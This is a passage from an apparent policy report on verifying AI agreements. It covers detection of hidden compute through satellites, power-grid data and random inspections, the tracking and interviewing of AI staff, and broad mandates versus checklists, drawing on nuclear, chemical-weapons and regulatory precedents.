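Satellites reliably find data centres only above about 10 megawatts. Smaller ones give off a weaker signal and have more lookalikes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary American businesses also use about 0.1 megawatts.

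The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, in which a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. But nobody was trying to hide these sites. Koopmanschap and Barten say even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out if they are deliberately hidden.

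Sites below the satellite limit are already large enough to matter. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could repeat the main training run of DeepSeek's V3 in a little over three months. The American threshold for data centres with Chinese customers is about 760 H100s, or roughly 1 megawatt, so officials will have to enforce it from records and tips. Better algorithms will keep lowering the size at which a site matters. A million missing chips could also be split among 100 sites of 10,000 chips each, or 10,000 sites of 100.

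A good register would at least stop the problem from growing. If every new chip were monitored from the start, reviewers would only have to search for existing chips, which would gradually wear out and fall behind newer hardware.

### What a small site looks like on the power grid

Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that electricity records can pick out small sites, because these sites use an ordinary amount of power. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, is more hopeful, mainly because a site's pattern of power use is more unusual than its total use. Training can run around the clock, while most businesses close at night.

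Parshall starts with a site of 16 H100-equivalents, the largest that could go unregistered under a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A developer could in principle spread one training run over many such sites, each training its own copy of the model and occasionally exchanging updates with the others.

A server with eight H100s has a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.28 per chip. In practice it runs at about 80% of that, so 16 chips use about 16 kilowatts. Cooling adds between 30% and 110%, and Parshall assumes 60%, which brings the total at the meter to about 26 kilowatts, about as much as 20 American households use. Newer chips need about 15 to 18 kilowatts for the same computing, so electricity use will become a weaker signal as hardware improves.

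No ordinary home uses that much power on average, so a search can concentrate on businesses. About 943,000 of America's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts. Reviewers can narrow these down by load factor, which is average use divided by peak use. It is about 0.5 for a typical business and close to 1 for a site that trains continuously.

Parshall found that only six of 796 buildings with measured data and an average load above 50 kilowatts had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. In a computer model of the national building stock, about eight of 492,000 such buildings did. Applied nationally, the measured share would give about 3,700 buildings, far more than the model's eight. Either number is small enough to inspect, but neither source covers buildings that average between 25 and 50 kilowatts, a range that would include a 16-chip site with its own meter.

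Readings from further up the grid are less useful. In tests that added a simulated 16-chip site to recordings from the Caltech campus, a detector caught at least 98% of switch-ons at one building's meter. At the campus's main supply, the detector did no better on the total load than when there was no site. False alarms are a problem too. One a day might be tolerable on a single feeder, the line from a substation to its local customers, but across all 200,000 or so American feeders that would mean about 6 million a month. These results come from the paper's appendices, which Parshall says are AI-generated, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

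### How many buildings inspectors would have to visit

A chip site that shares a meter with a much larger business doesn't stand out in the readings, so Parshall proposes random inspections to find such sites. A training run of 10^26 operations, spread over 16-chip sites and finished within two years, would need about 130 such sites. About 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to host one without an obvious change in their bills.

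If inspectors visit n of these at random, any given hidden site escapes with probability 1 − n/235,000. All 130 escape only if each of them does, so:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − n/235,000)^130

For this to be 95%, the chance that all of them escape has to be 5%. That requires n/235,000 = 1 − 0.05^(1/130), or about 0.0228, so n is about 5,350. Over two years, that is just under 2,700 inspections a year. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration makes about 30,000 workplace inspections a year.

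Visiting 2.3% of the buildings gives the inspectors a 95% chance of success because they need to find only one of the 130 sites, and any one will do. They would find three on average, with a 5% chance of finding none.

The sum depends on several assumptions:

- An inspection always finds a site that is there.
- Inspectors choose at random, don't repeat visits, and have the right to enter.
- Hidden sites stay where they are for the whole two years.
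- The business that shares the meter uses at least five times as much power as the hidden site. Parshall assumes that a check of meter readings would catch the site at any smaller business.
- Finding one site is enough to expose the run.

Some of these can fail without ruining the method. The table shows how the number changes, using Parshall's figures for the imperfect meter check and for the smaller and larger runs.

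| Assumption changed | Inspections a year |
| --- | --- |
| none | 2,700 |
| 99% chance of a find instead of 95% | 4,100 |
| inspectors miss half the sites they visit | 5,400 |
| a simple meter check misses some sites at smaller businesses | 5,100 |
| both kinds of miss | 10,200 |
| the run uses 10^27 operations (about 1,300 sites) | 270 |
| the run uses 10^25 operations (13 sites) | 24,000 |

The last row is the most worrying. A smaller run needs fewer sites, so inspectors have fewer chances to find one. If inspectors also don't know how large each site is, they have to cover every possible size, and detecting a run of 10^25 operations would take about 40,000 visits a year. The method would work well for runs at California's threshold but poorly for runs at the EU's.

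Whether a 95% chance of detection deters cheating depends on the size of the gain and the penalty. Parshall assumes that an evader who is caught pays the penalty and also loses the gain. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below gain ÷ (gain + penalty). At 95%, the gain would have to be more than 19 times the penalty. A $10 billion fine therefore might not deter a developer that expects an advanced model to be worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

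### Stolen electricity in British Columbia

Utilities already look for hidden loads of this size. By the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year from BC Hydro, the provincial utility. Parshall estimates from police records that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak and that each used 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 AI chips.

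BC Hydro installed smart meters and later compared the electricity entering each feeder with what customers' meters recorded, using about 9,000 measurement points. The calculation resembles the one for nuclear material:

unexplained use = electricity supplied − metered use − losses in the lines

Suppose a feeder supplies 4,000 kilowatts, its customers' meters show 3,850, and engineers expect to lose 120 in the lines. That leaves 30 kilowatts unexplained, about what one growing site uses. But if the estimate of losses is wrong by one percentage point of the supply, the error is 40 kilowatts, more than the site uses. A sudden jump in the unexplained amount is therefore more informative than its level. In British Columbia, field crews confirmed a theft on site before the utility called the police.

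BC Hydro says theft fell by more than 80%, which is encouraging, but the feeder comparison explains only part of the drop. Theft had been falling since 2012, and the utility only began connecting the grid devices to its theft analysis in October 2014. Smart meters and the analysis of their data probably caused most of the early decline. The figures come from the utility itself, and an opposition politician disputed them at the time.

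A fall in stolen electricity also doesn't necessarily mean a fall in cannabis growing, because a grower who started paying the bill would disappear from the theft figures while carrying on as before. An AI developer would be more like that grower than like a thief, since it could easily afford its electricity. The feeder comparison finds only power that no meter records, so for a paying customer reviewers would have to rely on load patterns and inspections. The precedent shows that a utility can search a whole province for loads of about 26 kilowatts, but not that the same search would find chips whose owner pays for the power.

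### Privacy and legal objections to meter data

Electricity readings can reveal when people sleep, go to work or leave on holiday. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers with high usage, which police used to look for cannabis growers. According to court filings that Parshall cites, the threshold for high usage fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023, equivalent to an average draw of only 3.8 kilowatts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued.

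A search for AI chips could use a much higher threshold than Sacramento's, since a 16-chip site uses about seven times as much electricity as the city's later cut-off. Reviewers could therefore exclude homes altogether and miss very little. Parshall notes that American law protects businesses from searches less strongly than homes, and that officials can sometimes use administrative warrants to inspect businesses. But electricity data can also reveal business secrets, since a factory's load pattern can show a competitor how many shifts it runs.

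Utilities could reduce the intrusion by checking the readings themselves and passing on only the addresses that meet a published test. Regulators would also have to bar other uses of the list, such as tax investigations. The falling threshold in Sacramento is a good reason to write the limit into law, since officials with a working search tool tend to expand what they search for. Feeder readings are more private because they combine many customers' use, but the Caltech tests suggest they may not show a small site at all.

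The legal basis is a bigger obstacle for a voluntary pledge. An auditor hired by a developer can ask for the electricity bills of every site the developer admits to owning, but it has no right to see the records of 235,000 unrelated businesses. Only a government with a suitable law could run this search.

### What electricity records leave out

Parshall's method tests whether declarations are complete only by looking for undeclared sites. It doesn't check what declared data centres do with their chips, or whether they have more chips than they declared. Combining grid data with measurements inside a declared data centre might help detect undeclared chips there, but Parshall leaves this for later work. The method also excludes sites that generate their own electricity off the grid, which matters more as AI companies build their own power plants.

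Parshall also assumes that the readings are honest. That is reasonable when a government checks companies in its own country, but much less so when the government itself is under review. Neither the United States nor China is likely to give the other its national meter data, and each would have reason to doubt what it received. Satellites do not need the other side's cooperation, but they miss the smaller sites.

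Hidden sites also depend on people who could report them. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip site would need about one hands-on repair a year, enough work across 130 sites to keep one or two technicians busy. Electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice the equipment.

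## Tracking and interviewing personnel

A hidden project needs researchers as well as technicians, and researchers can do a lot with very few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. A cluster of eight would be half the size of the smallest site in Parshall's search, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

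Equipment records also can't show that half of a safety team has moved to a product launch, or that two engineers remember the same test differently, so reviewers need information about people.

### Registers, job moves, papers and interviews

| Method | What reviewers collect | What it can reveal | How a party could defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff register | the party's own list of who works on which project | a safety team that shrinks before a release | list people under projects they don't work on |
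| Employment monitoring | where individual researchers work, including after they leave | several specialists who join the same unknown firm | use people whom nobody thought to follow |
| Publication tracking | papers, patents and conference talks | a group that stops publishing | keep publishing minor results |
| Formal interviews | answers from named people to agreed questions | an account that conflicts with the records or with a colleague's | rehearse the answers |

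A staff register depends on the organisation's honesty and covers only its own staff. Reviewers can check it against payroll and door records. Scher notes that companies already use badge logs and network activity to catch employees who secretly hold a second job. Employment monitoring tracks people rather than organisations, so it is better than a register for detecting work that moves to a contractor or an affiliate.

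Scher also suggests a low-effort addition to the register. Five or more employees from different divisions would periodically sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way or planned. Scher accepts that this would do little against a highly competent cheat. It might still help a later interviewer, because anyone who had signed falsely would have to repeat a specific lie or contradict it.

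### Flerov and the missing papers

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split by themselves. In early 1942 Flerov, by then in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no responses and noticed that the leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Flerov concluded that their work had become secret, and that spring he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

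He was right about the secrecy, but his letter probably mattered less than the story suggests, because Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research in 1941.

Flerov's inference worked because fission had been an active subject with few leading authors, who had no ordinary reason to all stop publishing at once. AI companies already keep many of their methods from competitors, so a reviewer would learn little from a company publishing nothing on a subject. The reviewer would learn more if one group suddenly stopped publishing on it while others in the field continued.

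Scher thinks the IAEA's practice of checking declarations against scientific literature would transfer easily to AI, but expects it to work mainly against people who break the rules openly, such as by publishing forbidden research on principle. A careful government could have its secret researchers keep publishing dull papers.

### Following researchers from job to job

The most detailed proposal for employment monitoring comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft treaty is also the source of Parshall's 16-chip limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Reviewers would monitor the employment of people who had worked on the banned subjects or who work on closely related ones.

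Whether tracking personnel is practical depends on how many people reviewers have to follow. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. An agency could keep track of 5,000 careers, but following 70,000 would be much harder. A violator who knew that reviewers followed only the 5,000 would recruit people outside that group.

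One precedent for tracking personnel is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. The Center offered scientists a livelihood, which made them easier to track and less tempted to sell their skills. A similar scheme for AI would cost more, since AI researchers are among the best-paid employees in the world.

Governments already restrict what such people may do, though they do it for national advantage rather than to check pledges. Under the American "deemed export" rule, an employer needs a licence before sharing certain controlled technologies with a foreign national, even inside the United States. Since 2022, American citizens and residents have also needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips at some Chinese plants. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had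 told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.

These rules show that states can control the work and travel of specialists when they want to. They also mean that reviewers can't interview a researcher abroad if the researcher's government won't let them leave.

### Iraqi scientists and their minders

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes. That September, Iraqi officials held a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors refused to hand back documents they had found. The documents included personnel records from the secret nuclear programme, which inspectors could use to identify people to interview.

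Interviews helped expose Iraq's biological weapons because inspectors had independent evidence to ask the scientists about. Iraqi scientists denied for years that the country had made any such weapons. But inspectors learned from suppliers that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient for culturing bacteria, which was far more than its hospitals could use. The scientists could not explain the excess convincingly. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, but did not admit putting them in weapons until after a senior official defected in August.

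In November 2002 the Security Council gave inspectors much stronger powers. They could interview anyone in private, without government observers, and could take interviewees and their families out of Iraq. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Council on 7 March 2003 that his team had asked 38 people for private interviews and that only ten had agreed to its terms. The inspectors left before they had interviewed anyone abroad, and the invasion began that month.

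Investigators found no weapons stockpiles in Iraq after the 2003 invasion, so the scientists who had denied that any remained were mostly telling the truth. At the time nobody could be sure, because frightened or coached scientists would have said the same thing. A party that keeps its pledge therefore benefits from letting staff speak freely, because even true answers won't clear it if they are given in front of minders.

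### Syria after 2024

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that inspectors have since verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria declared, and that the declared chemicals removed from the country in 2014 have also been destroyed. But from 2014 onwards, the OPCW identified 26 outstanding issues with the declaration, some involving large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may never have declared.

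Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024, and the new authorities let inspectors talk to people who had worked on Syria's chemical weapons programme. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that in August 2025, chemical weapons experts from the old government told inspectors about undeclared storage containers and 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Poor security delayed a visit until January 2026. Inspectors then found 14 large, empty containers, but the cylinders had disappeared.

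By May, samples, documents and interviews had led the OPCW to think that Syria might have to declare at least four of the sites inspectors had visited. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at other sites that month, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta. The OPCW does not say what led it to those sites, so it would be wrong to credit the interviews with the whole discovery. Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs by September, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

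Progress on the original list was much slower. The OPCW counted seven of the 26 issues as resolved in March 2026 and still seven in May, and more than 100 further locations may have had some part in the programme. An expert can name a base quickly, but inspectors then have to reach it safely, take samples and wait for laboratory results. They also have about 100,000 documents from Syria to read, according to *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, 2026), a report by the Syrian state news agency. Inspectors can use these documents to check what an expert remembers, and can ask the expert about anything the documents leave out.

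The experts spoke after Assad's government, which had employed them, had fallen. Their evidence shows that insiders knew things inspectors had failed to establish in more than ten years, but it gives little indication of whether they would have talked while Assad could still punish them. The nearest equivalent at an AI company would be to interview people who have left, provided no contract stops them from answering.

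### An interview protocol for AI staff

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have an explicit right to interview a facility's staff. For AI, Scher and Thiergart rate interviews as highly feasible within a year, unlike most of the technical methods they cover. Several proposals for AI agreements give more detail, and they are mostly compatible.

Reviewers first have to decide whom to interview. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the people likely to know about each kind of violation. Researchers and engineers would know about a false account of a training run, while builders, security guards, suppliers and procurement staff might know about an undeclared data centre. Since the party under review could leave people out or send impostors, reviewers would compare its list of personnel with publications and social media, and check that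 each person knows what someone in that job should know.

Interviews should take place where the employer can't listen. Scher and Thiergart want neutral locations and guarantees of safety. Baker and colleagues suggest a building near the company's offices that the reviewers secure. The company would have to send relevant employees there regularly, and every visit would last the same time, so that nobody attracts suspicion by staying longer. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, also favour regular meetings, because a determined violator might block its employees from contacting reviewers.

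Scher would allow the researcher's home country to oversee the interview, to prevent misconduct by foreign inspectors. That is a reasonable protection against bullying or recruitment by a foreign intelligence service, but it also puts a government minder in the interview, as happened in Iraq. One compromise would be an observer who can see the room but can't hear the answers. Another would be a lawyer chosen by the interviewee, though in some countries the government would choose the lawyer.

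Both sides would agree on the questions beforehand. States have long feared that inspectors would spy for foreign industries, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists precautions from earlier treaties, such as escorting inspectors throughout a visit and examining their equipment on arrival. An agreed list of questions similarly protects secrets during interviews. Interviewers could ask "Did you work on the test that this report describes?" but not "How does the training method work?", because the answer would reveal a trade secret. If interviewers stray from the list, the employee can tell the employer.

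Reviewers then compare the answers with the declarations. Baker and colleagues describe a simple way to do this without showing the reviewers any secrets. An employee sits at a computer and reads the company's claims about his or her own work, while representatives of both sides supervise from where they can't see the screen. The employee tells the reviewers whether the claims are accurate.

Suppose a developer declares that 12 engineers spent two weeks in March testing whether a model could help make biological weapons. Reviewers interview the engineers separately and ask which version they tested, when they finished and who wrote the report. Honest people forget dates, so one or two mismatches mean little. If seven of the 12 say they were working on something else, the reviewers should ask for the computer logs.

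Interviewees need protection after the interview too, because a company might dismiss them months later and give another reason. Reviewers would need to track what happens to them, which is another use for employment monitoring. Staff who come forward unasked need further protections.

### How well accomplices lie

Baker and colleagues treat interviews as one of six layers of verification but call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on accomplices' ability to lie undetected. The formula used for hidden chip sites shows how much rides on that. Suppose k accomplices each have a chance q of giving something away in an interview, independently of one another:

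chance that at least one slips = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If each of 50 accomplices has a 5% chance of slipping up, the chance that at least one does is 92%. If better preparation cuts each person's chance to 1%, the chance of at least one slip falls to 39%. No one has measured how likely individual AI researchers are to slip up, and slips are unlikely to be independent, because one good coach can improve everyone's story at once.

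The choice of whom to interview also matters. If the 50 accomplices are among 1,000 employees and reviewers interview only 100 at random, the 92% drops to about 22%. Reviewers are therefore likely to gain more from working out who was close to a project than from using a longer list of questions.

Better lie detection would raise q, and Scher proposes research into it. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend such research because governments could abuse the technology. Existing polygraphs would be a poor substitute. The CIA and the NSA require them for all personnel, but scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Suppose ten of the 5,000 researchers at top companies are hiding something, and a test catches 80% of liars but wrongly flags 10% of honest people. The test would flag eight liars and 499 honest researchers. Scher thinks even a weak signal could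 prompt further investigation, but investigating about 500 innocent people to find eight guilty ones would quickly make reviewers unwelcome.

The violator can also limit how many people know about the violation. Wasil and colleagues list small organisations and strict secrecy as ways to escape informants, and note that a developer could finish its work in an organisation that never registered as an AI developer. Interviews are most useful against large projects, which are hard to run without telling many people what they are for.

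### When AI does more of the research

Until now, AI projects have involved many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including most of the people who built the data centres. But AI systems now write most of the code at the leading developers and do a growing share of the research. If a secret project that once needed 50 people needs only five, and each person still has a 5% chance of revealing it in an interview, the chance that interviews expose it falls from 92% to 23%, even if reviewers interview all five.

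Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain as managers, overseers of the AI and staff who build and repair data centres. This is probably right for the next few years, but these people are less useful to a reviewer than the researchers they replace. A repair technician can confirm that a building is full of chips but may not know whether the chips are running a forbidden experiment, and the managers who do know have the most to lose.

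Scher writes that most AI research currently needs both experts and compute, but will need only compute once AI can do the experts' work. AI systems that do research are easy to copy and hard to find, though monitoring them raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Reviewers could use software to scan what AI models are working on and flag forbidden research. This would work somewhat like a staff register, but it would cover only models running on chips that reviewers already monitor. Personnel tracking is therefore most useful now, and reviewers should not rely on it as a permanent substitute for finding hidden chips.

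### Privacy, free research and repression

A list of a country's best AI researchers, with their employers and movements, would be valuable to people other than reviewers. Between 2010 and 2012, assassins killed four Iranian scientists linked to the country's nuclear programme. Iran alleged that the killers had used information from UN bodies, including from IAEA interviews. Whether or not that was true, a scientist who believed it would have good reason to refuse an interview.

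Monitoring also discourages lawful work. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce the effort devoted to banned research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Penalties that deter people this strongly would probably also drive them away from permitted subjects close to the banned ones. Scher and colleagues try to limit this effect by exempting research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis and climate modelling. Their reviewers would still watch people in fields close to the banned ones, and a project on medical images might lead to a general improvement in training methods.

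The most serious objection is that a repressive government could use the system against its critics. Scher warns of political repression and the suppression of legitimate research, and Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the tracking of researchers. They reply that unrestricted development is more dangerous, because it could leave a handful of people in control of superintelligence. Only readers who share that forecast will find this reply convincing, and even then it does not address the risk to dissidents whose government learns from the register where they work.

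Their safeguards are narrow legal powers, joint control by several countries, and openness about how governments use the system. Joint control would help prevent a government from misusing foreigners' data, but it could hardly stop a government from misusing its own domestic register. Baker and colleagues would instead limit the scope by reviewing only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. That would leave most academics alone, but it would miss the small experiments that make personnel tracking attractive.

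Checking a company's pledge calls for much less tracking. The auditor could keep the staff register on the company's premises, use numbers in place of names, and ask for a name only when an entry doesn't match the other records. Employees would have to know what the auditor records and for how long. Nobody would need to follow them home or to their next job unless they had agreed to it for their own protection after an interview.

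## Broad mandates and checklists

An agreed list of interview questions protects a company's secrets, but it also lets the company see what reviewers won't ask its staff. Any checklist of questions, tests or sites that reviewers publish has the same drawback.

Lawyers discuss the problem as a choice between rules and standards. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) defines a rule as prescribing an action for given circumstances, and a standard as setting a goal but leaving the action open. A checklist is a set of rules. It lets a company prepare, makes results comparable between companies, and lets a regulator defend a finding by pointing to a numbered line. A broad mandate is closer to a standard. Reviewers can pursue whatever they come across, but they can also use that freedom to harass a company or go easy on it, and the company can dispute their authority.

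A broad mandate also needs enough staff. Suppose a developer has 20 possible shortcuts, the fine is $20 million, and reviewers can give 12 listed shortcuts a 50% chance of detection each or all 20 a 30% chance. If each shortcut is worth $5 million, the broad review deters all 20, while the checklist leaves eight unchecked. If each is worth $8 million, deterrence requires a 40% chance of detection, so the broad review deters none. The checklist still deters 12, but a developer that needs only one shortcut will use one of the other eight.

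### A general ban with lists attached

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines the two approaches. Its "general-purpose criterion" forbids the use of any toxic agent as a weapon, as Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) explains. States may make and hold toxic chemicals for purposes such as industry, medicine and research, but only in types and quantities that fit the purpose. The treaty therefore allows a chlorine plant but bans a chlorine bomb, even though chlorine is on none of its lists.

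Those lists, called schedules, mainly determine what states declare and where inspectors routinely go. The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2025:

| Category | Example | Inspections in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1: few uses except as weapons | sarin, ricin | 11 |
| Schedule 2: some commercial use | thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | 49 |
| Schedule 3: large-scale commercial use | phosgene, used to make plastics | 10 |
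| Other chemical plants | unlisted organic chemicals made in bulk | 130 |

Even the routine system goes well beyond the schedules, since 65% of the inspections were at plants in the last category. But that category covers only plants that make tens or hundreds of tonnes a year, so it excludes a laboratory that makes a few grams of an unlisted poison.

States can add chemicals to the schedules, but slowly. After the 2018 poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England, states took until November 2019 to agree to list the Novichok family of nerve agents, and the change took effect in June 2020. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, states then had 30 days to declare certain existing facilities that held the newly listed chemicals, with inspections to follow as soon as possible.

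That August, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. The OPCW found that the agent resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not on the list, according to Meduza's *OPCW confirms that Navalny was poisoned with a toxin resembling Novichok* (2020). The poisoner probably did not choose it to get around the list, because the general ban made its use illegal whether or not it was listed.

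### Epibatidine

Navalny survived, but he died in a Russian prison in February 2024. On 14 February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, and they accused Russia of violating the Convention.

Epibatidine is a toxin from a frog native to South and Central America. Chemists have made it in laboratories since the 1990s while searching for new painkillers, but they gave up on it as a drug because a useful dose is too close to a dangerous one. The OPCW says it is more toxic than the nerve agent VX, yet it is not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules.

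Russia rejected the accusation as "absurd insinuations". It added that it was ready for an expert discussion based on facts, according to Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026). Because epibatidine occurs in nature, the case might instead have belonged under the Biological Weapons Convention. The choice of treaty matters because that convention has no inspectors.

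On 2 March the OPCW's director-general replied to the five governments that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people counts as a chemical weapon, whatever its origin or method of production. The director-general later told the organisation's council that ricin and saxitoxin, which living things also produce, have long been on Schedule 1, and that a case can fall under both treaties. If the Convention had banned only listed chemicals, it would not have covered epibatidine. Because its ban is broader, the director-general could answer the legal question in about two weeks.

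The general ban did less to establish what had happened. The five governments relied on their own investigations, then used a treaty procedure that gives the accused state ten days to clarify a concern, though a clarification is only that state's own account. According to a cover note from the chair of the OPCW council, Russia answered on 13 March, eight days after the date of the OPCW note that enclosed the request.

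The OPCW's mandate is also much narrower than the ban. A 2018 decision told its staff to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, but member states would have to approve similar arrangements for any other country. The director-general said the staff had no authority to act on their own initiative over alleged attacks in Sudan. Russia's representative told the council in October 2025 that naming perpetrators goes beyond the Convention, according to TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025). The drafters of an AI pledge would have to decide both how much to forbid and how much reviewers may investigate.

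A ban based on purpose is harder to enforce before anyone is hurt. Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* points out that the exceptions for peaceful uses depend on intent, so a gram of epibatidine may be lawful in a pain clinic's laboratory but not in a poisoner's. Finding the substance does not settle whether someone has broken the ban, and the same is true of finding an undeclared cluster of chips.

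### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Nuclear inspectors in Iraq had broad legal goals but made narrow checks. During the 1980s the IAEA regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared there. Iraqi scientists were meanwhile working on uranium enrichment at the same site, in buildings the inspectors did not routinely enter.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers uncovered a large secret nuclear programme in Iraq. One of its main methods was to separate uranium in calutrons, machines that use huge electromagnets. The United States had used calutrons for its first atomic bomb and then abandoned them as inefficient, so few experts expected anyone to build them again, and they received little attention in export controls. Iraq had other reasons to choose them, since much of the design information was public and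 the parts were fairly easy to make. But a checklist based on the methods experts expected would still have missed them.

The discovery pushed the IAEA to check for completeness as well as correctness. The agency could take some of the new steps under its existing authority, such as wiping surfaces for traces of uranium at places its inspectors already visited. Others required states' consent. In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state can add to its existing one. It requires a state to declare, among other things:

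- research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it uses no nuclear material;
- uranium mines and the plants that process their ore;
- what each building on a nuclear site is for;
- the manufacture and export of certain equipment, such as centrifuge parts;
- plans for developing the fuel cycle over the next ten years.

It also gives inspectors wider access, including to some places the state has not declared.

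The Protocol still relies on lists, but they cover most of the steps toward a weapon, so analysts can check one entry against another. A state that makes centrifuge parts but declares neither an enrichment plant nor any exports has to explain where the parts went.

The Protocol took effect in South Korea in February 2004. That August, the new declarations it required led the government to tell the IAEA that scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers in 2000 without reporting it. South Korea wanted to clear up its record, but a state with more to hide can refuse the Protocol, which is voluntary, or stop applying it, as Iran did in 2021.

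Auditors who examine only a developer's released models are in much the same position as the inspectors at Tuwaitha. Under the Protocol's approach, a developer would also have to declare the models it uses internally, the purpose of each large computing cluster, and its plans for future training. Auditors could then compare these declarations with one another, even if none revealed a breach on its own.

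### Pollution inspectors in Gujarat

Broad mandates depend on reviewers choosing well, including where to look. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested this with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, which has strict limits but too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules require.

According to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, the researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 high-polluting plants to receive extra inspections and left the other 479 as a comparison group. Each plant in the first group was to get a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each of the next three quarters, or about three visits a year on average. The regulator could not choose which of these plants got the extra visits.

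The number of inspections more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. The random visits also found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. Duflo and colleagues suspected that poor targeting explained the weak effect. They couldn't confirm this from the experiment alone, because it changed both the number of visits and how they were chosen, so they modeled how the regulator picks its targets.

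They found that when the regulator chooses which plants to inspect, it visits half of them less than once a year and may visit the ones it expects to be dirtiest ten times a year. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

The weak effect of the extra visits is the firmer finding because it comes directly from the experiment, while the threefold advantage depends on the model being right about how plants respond. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, so discretion helped even though the regulator often guessed wrong. An auditor new to an AI company might know even less, so the advantage could be smaller.

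The study concerns discretion over whom to inspect. Gujarat's inspectors still measured pollution against fixed limits, so the results are little evidence of what would happen if inspectors could also decide what counts as a violation. The results do qualify the case for choosing sites at random. Reviewers in the inspection game had no useful leads, but reviewers who have leads should follow them and also make a smaller number of random visits, so that any site might be inspected.

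### Nursing homes in Australia and the United States

Braithwaite and Braithwaite studied discretion over what counts as a violation. In 1987, after a series of scandals, Australia adopted 31 broad standards for nursing homes, including requirements that staff respect residents' dignity and that the home be "homelike". The United States had more than 500 federal standards by 1986. With state rules added, most American inspectors had over a thousand to check.

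American regulators were aghast at the vague Australian standards, and the Braithwaites expected the standards to produce erratic ratings. To test this, two experienced nurses rated 50 homes in two Australian states, with one nurse visiting each home alongside the official inspectors. The nurse and the inspectors rated each standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action, and did not confer until both had finished. Even on the "homelike" standard, they gave the same rating in 88% of homes. The Braithwaites compared the results with earlier American studies in which two teams inspected the same homes.

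| Where | Homes | Time between the two inspections | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two Australian states | 50 | none | correlation of 0.93 between total scores |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | none | both teams cited 58% of the violations |
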